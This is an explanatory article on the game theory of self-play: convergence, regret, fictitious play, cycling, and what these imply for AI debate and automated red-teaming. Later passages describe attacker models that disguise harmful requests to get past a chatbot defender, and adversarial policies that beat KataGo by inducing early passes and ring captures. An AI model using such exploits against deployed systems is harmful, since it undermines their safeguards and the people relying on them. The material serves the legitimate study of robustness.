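# Why self-play convergence guarantees fail outside two-player zero-sum games, and what that means for AI debate

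## What is self-play, and what would it mean for it to succeed?

Self-play trains a machine-learning system against or alongside current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Developers normally have to build the environment in which the program acts. Self-play automatically supplies the hardest part of that environment, the other players, and they get stronger as the program does. The method has produced superhuman play in Go, chess and poker. AI safety researchers now want to use it to get truthful answers from models with more knowledge than their supervisors, and to make chatbots resistant to attack. Whether it can do so depends on what self-play training reliably reaches, which is a question in game theory.

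Self-play methods differ in which copy of itself the learner plays against. In the simplest, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) calls vanilla self-play, the learner always plays its most recent copy. Fictitious self-play draws the opponent at random from all earlier copies, so the learner has to cope with all of them and cannot specialise against the latest. Other methods draw only from recent copies, or favour the old copies that the learner still struggles against.

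### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. When there are two players with a few actions each, the whole game can be written as a table called a payoff matrix. In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ. Each cell of the game's payoff matrix gives Even's payoff first.

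| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what everyone else is doing. If Even shows heads, Odd's best response is tails. Even's best response to tails is tails, Odd's best response to that is heads, and Even's best response to heads is heads, which restarts the cycle. Whichever fixed choices the two players make, one of them would earn more by switching.

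Players can avoid being exploited by randomising. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action (a pure strategy puts all the probability on one). Suppose Odd shows heads with probability q. Even's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. Both are zero if q is one half; otherwise one is positive, and Even can exploit it. The same calculation applies to Odd's payoffs when Even randomises, so a fair coin flip by each player is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided the players may randomise.

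Rock-paper-scissors extends the same idea to three actions. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Paper** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) point out in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that every strategy is a best response to this even mixture, because every strategy earns zero on average against it. That includes "always rock", which loses every round to an opponent who notices it and plays paper. A learner can therefore do as well as possible against its current opponent and still end up with a strategy that the next opponent can exploit.

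### Zero-sum, general-sum and multiplayer games

The payoffs in every cell of both tables add up to zero, so these are zero-sum games. If they added up to some other fixed number, the game would be constant-sum, but players should play it the same way, because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which action gives the highest payoff. In either case, with two players, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *From Optimality to Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, includes the two-player condition in its definition of pure competition, because interests can be exactly opposed only if there are two players.

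In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the players may share some interests. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses a very small example in which two players want only to make the same choice.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are in equilibrium if both play a, if both play b, or if each flips a fair coin to choose between them. With coin flips, they earn only half as much on average.

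In a game with three players, an equilibrium strategy can leave a player open to losses even when the payoffs add up to zero. MacQueen and Wright give an example called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, while Players 1 and 2 can each attack Player 0 or attack each other. A successful attack moves an amount β from the victim to the attacker, and if Players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. Suppose Player 0 relaxes while the other two fight. Everyone earns zero, and this is an equilibrium because if either attacker alone switched to Player 0, it would gain β from Player 0 and lose β to the other attacker. But if both switch at once, Player 0 loses 2β without having changed its strategy. An equilibrium rules out profitable changes by one player at a time, but not by two players together.

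### Regret

An equilibrium is a resting point. To analyse learners on their way to one (or on their way somewhere else), theorists use regret: how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout. Over T rounds,

average regret = (total payoff of the best fixed action − total payoff actually earned) ÷ T.

If Odd shows heads seven times in ten rounds of matching pennies and Even matches four times, Even earns 4 − 6 = −2. Showing heads every time would have earned Even 7 − 3 = +4, so Even's regret is the difference, 6, or 0.6 a round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero as play continues, whatever the others do. Many practical algorithms have this property, and a theorem that assumes only no regret covers all of them, which is why MacQueen and Wright and many others start from that assumption.

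This standard is modest, though, because it holds the other players' past actions fixed, when in reality they would have reacted to a different choice. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a general-sum game in which two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −3 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −5. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, so the only joint behaviour without regret is for both to defect every time. Each then gets −3, when both could have had −1. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) argues that the standard is too weak for self-play in particular, because it treats each copy as a lone player facing an unpredictable world, when a designer who controls every copy could have made them cooperate.

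### Three meanings of success

DiGiovanni and Zell also found that different parts of the research literature use different definitions of good performance in self-play. Much confusion about what self-play guarantees comes from conflating three claims: that training converges, that it converges to an equilibrium, and that the resulting strategy does well against opponents not seen in training.

Settling down means that the strategies stop changing as training goes on. This may never happen, even if every change is an improvement. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that the naive approach, in which each side simply trains against the other's latest strategy, is appealing because a learner that keeps improving should eventually run out of improvements. But in matching pennies, the players keep switching between heads and tails forever, although each switch is a real improvement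 on what the player was doing before. Over a full cycle each player shows heads exactly half the time, so the average of the strategies is the equilibrium even though no single one of them is. Anyone who claims that training converges therefore has to specify whether they mean the last iterate (the strategy held at the end, which is what a training run ordinarily produces) or the average iterate (the average of all strategies held along the way).

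Training can also settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues warn that vanilla self-play can get stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves but a larger one would. Albrecht and colleagues describe a test that freezes every player but one, trains that player from scratch to do as well as it can against the rest, and repeats this for each player. If any player earns more than before, the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The test is conclusive in a small matrix game, but in a game played with sentences, the search may fail to find a better reply even if one exists.

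Self-play can also be judged by how well the strategies it learns do against new opponents. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's vulnerability as the payoff it earns against its training partners minus the lowest payoff it could earn against some specified set of new opponents. Suppose one training run on their coordination game learns a and a separate run learns b. Both runs have converged to an equilibrium, and each player earns 1 against a copy of itself. But if a player from one run is paired with a player from the other, both earn 0. Similarly, DORA, a program trained by self-play for the negotiation board game Diplomacy, plays well against copies of itself but, as MacQueen and Wright report, poorly against agents that play like humans.

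In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. This follows from the minimax theorem and applies to Go, chess and two-player poker. In other games, each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

### Debate and automated red-teaming

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge who could not have settled the question alone then picks a winner, and the verdict determines the debaters' rewards. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, in which case the best strategy is to be honest. Besides its record in board games, self-play suits debate because each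 debater meets a harder opponent as it improves, and because two copies with the same weights are matched in ability, so neither should be able to tell lies the other cannot expose. But the argument for honesty concerns optimal play, which training first has to find. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly requires the agent to converge to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies try to be helpful. Irving and colleagues admitted that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably get there. This condition now matters in practice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Gemini model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, rewarding the solver with r and the critic with 1 − r according to the judge's votes. They had an answer key for measuring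 the results. The tasks for which people want debate have no key, so nobody can look back over the run and pick the best saved version, and training has to settle on good behaviour by itself.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from a defender model, and the defender trains to withstand them. Developers have usually alternated between attacking a fixed model and patching the faults they found. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, object that attackers trained this way overfit to weaknesses that no longer exist, while defenders always lag behind the newest attack. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles at once. The attacker rewrites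 harmful requests to look innocent and innocent requests to look harmful, so that the defender cannot win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a two-player zero-sum game. They prove that if training converges, and converges to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt, including one nobody has written yet, is safe as scored by the reward model that judges the game. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also train an attacker and a defender together, but they set the rewards up as a non-zero-sum game, so the proof by Liu and colleagues does not cover their method.

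## What exactly is guaranteed when two players have opposite interests?

Suppose one player in a two-player zero-sum game has to announce its mixed strategy in advance, and the opponent then chooses whichever reply hurts it most. The announcement looks like a handicap. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game it costs nothing. Write u(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses the mixed strategy p and the second uses q, so that the second player's payoff is −u(p, q). The minimax theorem states that

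max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v.

On the left, the first player commits and the second replies; in the middle, the order is reversed. Both orders lead to the same number v, the value of the game, which is zero in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain that each player therefore has a strategy that secures the value whatever the other does. For the first player, this is the maxmin strategy, which has the highest worst-case payoff. Even an opponent who knows the strategy, or has ten times the computing power, can't push the first player's expected payoff below v.

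Every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff, whoever the opponent is. In equilibrium, the second player is making its best reply to the first. Because the second player's gain is exactly the first player's loss, that reply is also the most harmful one, so no other opponent can do the first player more damage.

Equilibrium strategies from different equilibria can also be combined. Consider a game in which the column player pays the row player these amounts.

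| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, it earns p against Left, 1 − p against Right and 1/4 against Safe. Its worst case is therefore 1/4 for every p from 1/4 to 3/4, and all of these strategies are optimal. The column player's only optimal strategy is Safe. One training run might produce a row player with p = 0.3 and another p = 0.7, and either player would secure at least 1/4 against any opponent. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026), the source of this game, explains that any optimal row strategy forms an equilibrium with any optimal column strategy because each player's optimal strategies solve a separate problem that doesn't depend on the other player's choice. The coordination game in the previous section lacks this property, so players from two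 successful runs could meet there and earn nothing.

### From low regret to equilibrium

If the payoff matrix is known and small, linear programming finds an optimal strategy directly. Self-play is for cases where the matrix is unknown or large, and the argument that it works there is short.

Let two learners play T rounds. Write p̄ and q̄ for the averages of the strategies they used, and ū for the first player's average payoff over those rounds. Expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the average payoff of a fixed strategy p against everything the opponent did is the same as its payoff against the opponent's average, u(p, q̄). If the first player's average regret is e₁, no fixed strategy would have beaten ū by more than e₁:

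max over p of u(p, q̄) ≤ ū + e₁.

The second player earns −ū on average. If its average regret is e₂, then

min over q of u(p̄, q) ≥ ū − e₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ū:

max over p of u(p, q̄) − min over q of u(p̄, q) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

The payoff u(p̄, q̄), from playing the two average strategies against each other, lies between the two terms on the left. So neither player can gain more than e₁ + e₂ by switching away from its average strategy, which is the definition of an (e₁ + e₂)-equilibrium. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits this theorem to Freund and Schapire's 1999 article, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*.

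The left-hand side of the last inequality is the duality gap, which is zero only at an equilibrium. Its first term is at least v, so the first player's average strategy earns at least v − e₁ − e₂ against any opponent, including those absent from training. The inequality also proves von Neumann's theorem, because the two sides of his equation must be equal if both learners' regret can be driven to zero.

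The proof requires learners with low regret, and Freund and Schapire's algorithm is a simple example. It gives every action a weight of 1 and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1, raised to the power of the loss that the action would have suffered, so it comes to favor actions with lower total losses. With n actions and losses between 0 and 1, the average regret after T rounds is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T, whatever the opponent does. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.015 with three actions and 0.054 with a million, although the learner must then update a million weights every round.

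### Fictitious play and its speed

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is an older procedure that doesn't use weights. Each player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to the resulting frequencies. Fictitious self-play is a modern relative, since doing well against a randomly drawn old copy of oneself amounts to doing well against the average of all the old copies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria.

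Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the sequence of moves for two players who start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. The table gives one player's totals at the ends of four of the scissors runs.

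| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's gain per round against these frequencies | Length of the latest run of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 | 5 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 | 11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 59 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 | 599 |

The player's move frequencies get steadily harder to exploit, even as their actual play becomes more predictable. By the end of round 900, the player had chosen scissors 59 times in a row, and an opponent playing rock would have won every one of those rounds.

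In this game, a hundred times as many rounds cut the error to a tenth, so the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's argument gives a far weaker bound, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, halving the error could take about 262,000 (2¹⁸) times as many rounds under Robinson's bound, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate.

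The conjecture is false, though settling it took more than sixty years. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gives a simple n-by-n game in which the error falls only as t^(−1/n), but it relies on breaking ties between equally good actions in the way that slows convergence most. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that a more careful version of the conjecture, with a fixed rule for ties, was probably true. Wang then built a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round and the error still falls only as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play moves from one copy to the next, and each copy undoes part of the progress made in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November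 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error falls as t^(−1/k), so no single exponent works for all zero-sum games. At k = 8 the game has 76 actions, and halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. The construction was developed with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked in the proof assistant Lean. It is still unknown which kinds of game obey Karlin's rate.

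Freund and Schapire's algorithm avoids this problem because its bound holds in every game. Fictitious play is slower in the worst case because it switches entirely to whichever action would have done best so far. This has some practical relevance because DeepMind used a version of fictitious self-play to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Robinson's theorem guarantees that the original procedure converges, but a developer can't use it to decide how long to train.

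The frequencies also don't have to settle on one equilibrium. Moon proves that they can't if one player has a range of optimal strategies that all use every action, and starts outside that range. In the Top-and-Bottom game, for example, once the row player's frequencies enter the optimal range, the column player plays only Safe, which gives the same payoff against both rows. The row player then has no reason to switch, so it keeps playing the same row until its frequencies leave the range at the other end. Every strategy along the way is close to optimal, so this doesn't harm the row player's security. But a developer who waits for the average strategy to stop moving before ending the run will never end it.

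### The latest strategy can move away from equilibrium

Both results so far are about averages. The last iterate can behave quite differently.

Matching pennies is enough to show this. Let x = 2p − 1, where p is Even's probability of showing heads, so that x is zero for a fair coin. Define y in the same way for Odd. Even's expected payoff works out to be just xy, which Even wants to raise and Odd wants to lower, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. In simultaneous gradient play, each player works out how the payoff changes with its own variable and takes a small step of size h in its favoured direction, at the same moment as the other:

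new x = x + hy, and new y = y − hx.

The squared distance from the equilibrium after the step is

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the two terms in 2hxy cancel. Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h², so the players spiral outwards from any starting point except the equilibrium itself. With h = 0.1, they complete a circle about every 63 steps. If nothing stops them, they are about 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps and about 145 times as far after 1,000. A smaller step slows the spiral down but never reverses it.

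In the real game, x and y can't go beyond −1 and 1, so the spiral runs into the edge. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that in two-action games like this one, the total regret of gradient play with a fixed step still grows only as √T. Average regret therefore goes to zero, and each player's average strategy approaches a fair coin flip, while the strategies they actually use stay away from it.

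*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that play can fail to converge even when the update rule isn't crude. The paper studies a broad family of no-regret methods, in which each player picks the mixture of actions that maximises what it would have earned so far minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. One choice of penalty gives Freund and Schapire's weights, and another gives a form of gradient play. The steps are infinitely small, which is the most favourable setting because average regret then falls as 1/t. Yet if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

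Their proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions, which determine the player's mixture. A cloud of starting points in the space of these differences keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink to a point. A quantity related to the distance from equilibrium also stays constant along every path, which keeps the cloud bounded. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started. In games without an equilibrium of this kind, the players gradually give up the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

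So even very low regret doesn't show that the current strategy is any good. With a payoff matrix, this is easy to fix by averaging two columns of probabilities. But averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, so a developer who wants the average strategy has to store old copies and draw one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Alternatively, the developer can change the update rule, for example by adding the optimistic steps that researchers devised to stop the spiral.

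### When the strategies are neural networks

The proof also relied on payoffs being linear in each player's probabilities. A developer training a network adjusts its weights instead, and the payoff can rise and fall many times as they change. The usual condition for an equilibrium in a game with continuous choices is that each player's payoff is concave in its own choice. This means that a weighted average of any two choices must give a payoff at least as high as the same weighted average of their payoffs. Gerard Debreu in 1952 and J. B. Rosen in 1965 proved that equilibria exist under this condition if the payoffs are continuous and the sets of choices are bounded, closed and convex.

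Daskalakis gives a small example of what happens without concavity in his lecture *Game Theory & Machine Learning*. The first player chooses a number x and the second chooses a number y, both between −1 and 1, and the second pays the first (x − y)². If the numbers differ, the second player does better by matching the first. If they are equal, the first does better by moving to the far end. No pair of numbers is therefore an equilibrium, although the game has two players and is zero-sum. The order of play again matters. If the first player has to commit, the second copies it and pays nothing. If the second has to commit, its best choice is 0, and it pays 1.

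This game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. The first player flips a coin between −1 and 1, the second stays at 0, and neither can do better. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that games with continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets of choices always have a randomised equilibrium. If each choice is a setting of all a network's weights, players must randomise over networks, and the equilibrium may require a population of them, possibly an infinite one. If the choices have no upper limit, a game may have no equilibrium, even a randomised one. For example, none exists when two players each name a number and the larger one wins.

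*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that gradient training can also converge to points that are not equilibria, even in zero-sum games. Suppose the first player's payoff is x² + 4xy + 2y², where it chooses x and the second player chooses y, and the second player's payoff is the negative of this. Near x = y = 0, simultaneous gradient play with small steps spirals in to that point and stops. But when y is 0, the first player's payoff is x², so x = 0 is its worst possible choice. It stays there because the second player's reaction pushes it back whenever it drifts away, and the training curve flattens as it would in ordinary convergence.

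*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid both cycling and false resting places in every game. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it meets two weak requirements: it stops only where both players' gradients are zero, and it avoids strict maxima, which are points where both players could reduce their losses by moving in any direction. Letcher then constructs a two-player game in which the only point with zero gradients is a strict maximum. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each player's loss also includes a private term that penalizes moving off to infinity. A reasonable algorithm can't settle anywhere in this game, so it must cycle forever or send both players' losses to infinity.

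The private terms mean this first game isn't strictly zero-sum, so Letcher adds a second game that is. Letcher proves that the gradient methods published as fixes for cycling, including optimistic updates, all cycle in this game from almost every starting point if their learning rates are small enough. It also follows that no continuous measure of progress can improve at every step of a reasonable algorithm that stays within bounds in these games. The loss is such a measure in ordinary training, but win rates against older copies are an unreliable substitute in self-play when strategies can beat each other in a circle.

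Letcher designed these two-variable games to be awkward, and leaves open whether the large games that interest practitioners behave the same way. Still, the theorem shows that we can't assume convergence just because a game is zero-sum and the optimiser is a good one. Daskalakis reports a similar worst-case result about computation. In zero-sum games without concavity, any method that learns about the game by querying payoffs and gradients may need exponentially many queries, in either the number of variables or the accuracy required, just to find a point where each player is approximately at rest.

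Games played in sentences have too many possible actions for a learner to keep a weight for each. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible reply as an action, so replies of n binary symbols give N = 2ⁿ actions. Instead of keeping weights, the learner is assumed to have an oracle, a procedure that instantly returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Such an oracle is an idealized version of a well-trained language model. Even so, the worst-case regret of any efficient method that uses it grows with √N, and for n = 200, √N is more than 10³⁰. If the oracle adds suitable random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret falls to the order of √(T ln N), which is manageable. A model that always finds the best answer to its opponent's past play may therefore be a poor no-regret learner, for much the same reason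 that fictitious play is slow.

### A checklist of premises

Anyone who wants to rely on the two-player zero-sum guarantee for a particular training method needs all five of these conditions.

1. There are two players. The proof replaces the opponent's history with its average strategy. With two opponents, separate averages lose any coordination between them, and the coordination may be what does the damage.
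2. Their payoffs are exactly opposed, up to a constant. The average payoff ū drops out of the derivation only because one learner's earnings are the other's losses. A reward that both can raise together leaves a remainder that low regret doesn't control.
3. The developer deploys the average strategy, or uses a method with its own proof that the last iterate converges in this kind of game.
4. The strategy space is rich and well-behaved enough. It must contain the mixtures that the equilibrium needs, and the payoffs must allow an equilibrium to exist. It must also contain every move that a later opponent could make, because "any opponent" in the theorem means any opponent choosing from the same list of actions.
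5. Learning is close to optimal. The guarantee is only as tight as e₁ + e₂, and both numbers measure regret against the best strategy in the whole space, including strategies that the training run never tried.

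## Why can an agent keep beating its past self without getting better?

In self-play, a new version of an agent can beat the one before it without being better, even though such wins are the most natural sign of progress. Suppose each version of a rock-paper-scissors agent trains only against its immediate predecessor, and the first version always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth is the same as the first.

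An agent can keep beating its past self at rock-paper-scissors without getting better because the game is non-transitive. Its three actions beat each other in a circle, so nobody can rank them from weakest to strongest. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play makes steady progress only if the game is transitive, meaning that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

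Self-play works very well when strength is a single quantity. Whatever helps an agent against one opponent then helps it against all of them, so in principle a developer could train it against any fixed opponent. But once the agent wins nearly every game, it gets almost no information about which changes would help. Self-play solves this problem by always supplying an opponent of about the same strength.

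### What a rating leaves out

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which assume that strength is a single quantity. If f(v) is the rating of agent v, then

probability that v beats w = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. It follows that odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 3 to 1, and C beats B at 3 to 1, then C should beat A at 9 to 1, which is a win rate of 90%.

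Suppose three successive versions from a self-play run, A, B and C, get these results. Each entry is the row player's win rate.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| **B** | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| **C** | 40% | 75% | 50% |

C wins 40% of its games against A, even though B beats A in 75% of games and C beats B in 75%. A developer who tests each version only against its predecessor would see the two 75% results and expect C to beat A in 90% of games.

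Balduzzi and colleagues prove that results like these always split into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and that ratings can capture only the transitive part. Subtracting 50 percentage points from each win rate gives a margin, where zero means an even match. Each version's rating is its average margin against all three versions, including itself: −5 for A, 0 for B and +5 for C. The transitive part of a match is the difference between the two versions' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the margin.

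| Match | Actual margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | +25 | +5 | +20 |
| C against B | +25 | +5 | +20 |
| A against C | +10 | −10 | +20 |

The cyclic part works like rock-paper-scissors. Each version gains 20 points against one opponent and loses 20 against the other, which averages to zero and so doesn't affect its rating. C has the best average of the three, but anyone who used the ratings to predict a match between A and C would pick the wrong winner.

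The theorem also covers agents defined by the weights of a neural network, in which case the average runs over all possible agents. Nobody can compute that, so ratings in practice are averages over whichever agents entered the tournament. The choice of entrants matters a great deal when there are cycles. If a tournament contains one rock player, one paper player and two scissors players, rock comes first with an average of +1/4 and paper comes last with −1/4, only because there are two scissors players. If the tournament contains only rock and paper, rock looks useless. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that an agent that seems inferior could always belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet. A more worrying possibility for a developer is that an agent that beats everything in the tournament may lose to one that never entered it.

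### Are strong players less prone to cycles?

People get better at chess and Go with practice, and self-play has produced programs that beat all of them, so strategies in these games can't only beat each other in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) explains this by proposing that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of about that strength. The few strategies that lose to almost everything are at the bottom. In the middle, many styles of play beat each other in cycles. There are fewer styles towards the top, where skill mostly decides the result. The paper argues that people keep playing a game only if practice makes them better and there are different ways to play it well.

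Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is extremely wide. Their proof uses strategies that spend the opening signalling an identity number to each other. In Go, each player can do this by placing stones on its own half of the board, and the order in which it fills 180 points can encode about 1,000 bits. Once the players have identified each other, they look up who should win in a fixed list, and the other player loses on purpose. Because the list can contain any pattern of results, Go must contain a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even tic-tac-toe has room for every possible pattern of results among 47 strategies. No human would play this way, but the strategies exist in the game, and a learning algorithm lacks the human judgment that would rule them out as silly.

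The narrow top is an empirical claim. To test it, the researchers generated about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by running two standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds. They added some agents that tried to lose, and recorded the result of every pairing in a table. They then computed an equilibrium of the table, set aside the agents it used as the top layer, and repeated this on the rest. In the real games, the layers were largest at medium strength and small near the top.

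They also simulated training on these tables. A population began with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, almost all runs reached the best strategies, which is part of the case for training against a population instead of a single copy. Some artificial games behaved differently. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the layers kept getting larger as the agents got stronger. In the disc game, where each agent is a point on a disc and beats the agents less than half a turn away in one direction, no population was large enough to stop the cycling.

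If this picture is right, plain self-play works in Go because tree search and a suitable network start the learner high on the spinning top, above most of the cycles. But the evidence on Go comes from a 3×3 board. A thousand agents are a tiny sample even for tic-tac-toe, which has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ behaviourally distinct strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that their sampling wasn't guaranteed to be uniform. The biggest problem is that the strong agents were search programs designed to play well in general. The researchers trained no agent to find the weaknesses of one particular strong player, so the study could easily have missed cycles that pass through such a specialist.

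### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this kind of specialist against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

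The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a random player would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, the attacker first trained against early versions with no search, then moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

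The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers easily fixed this by prohibiting KataGo from passing while the result could still change, after which the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

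A new attacker, trained against the patched version, lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures all of it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, and sometimes did not fall until one move before the capture.

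This attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The result is a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. KataGo's own training also shows a hint of cycling. The attack that worked on the latest network did not transfer well to a much earlier one, so later training made KataGo stronger in general but more vulnerable to this opponent.

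We can also express the result as exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a strategy compared with the value of the game. Any opponent we find gives a lower bound. If the players take each colour equally often, an unexploitable Go program scores at least 50% against anyone. KataGo scored less than 3% at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is more than 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human and any earlier copy of itself and still be almost maximally exploitable.

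The attacker could query KataGo's network, but that doesn't excuse the losses, because an equilibrium strategy secures the game's value even against an opponent who knows it completely. The attack also works without this access. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the technique from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same technique against several other leading programs.

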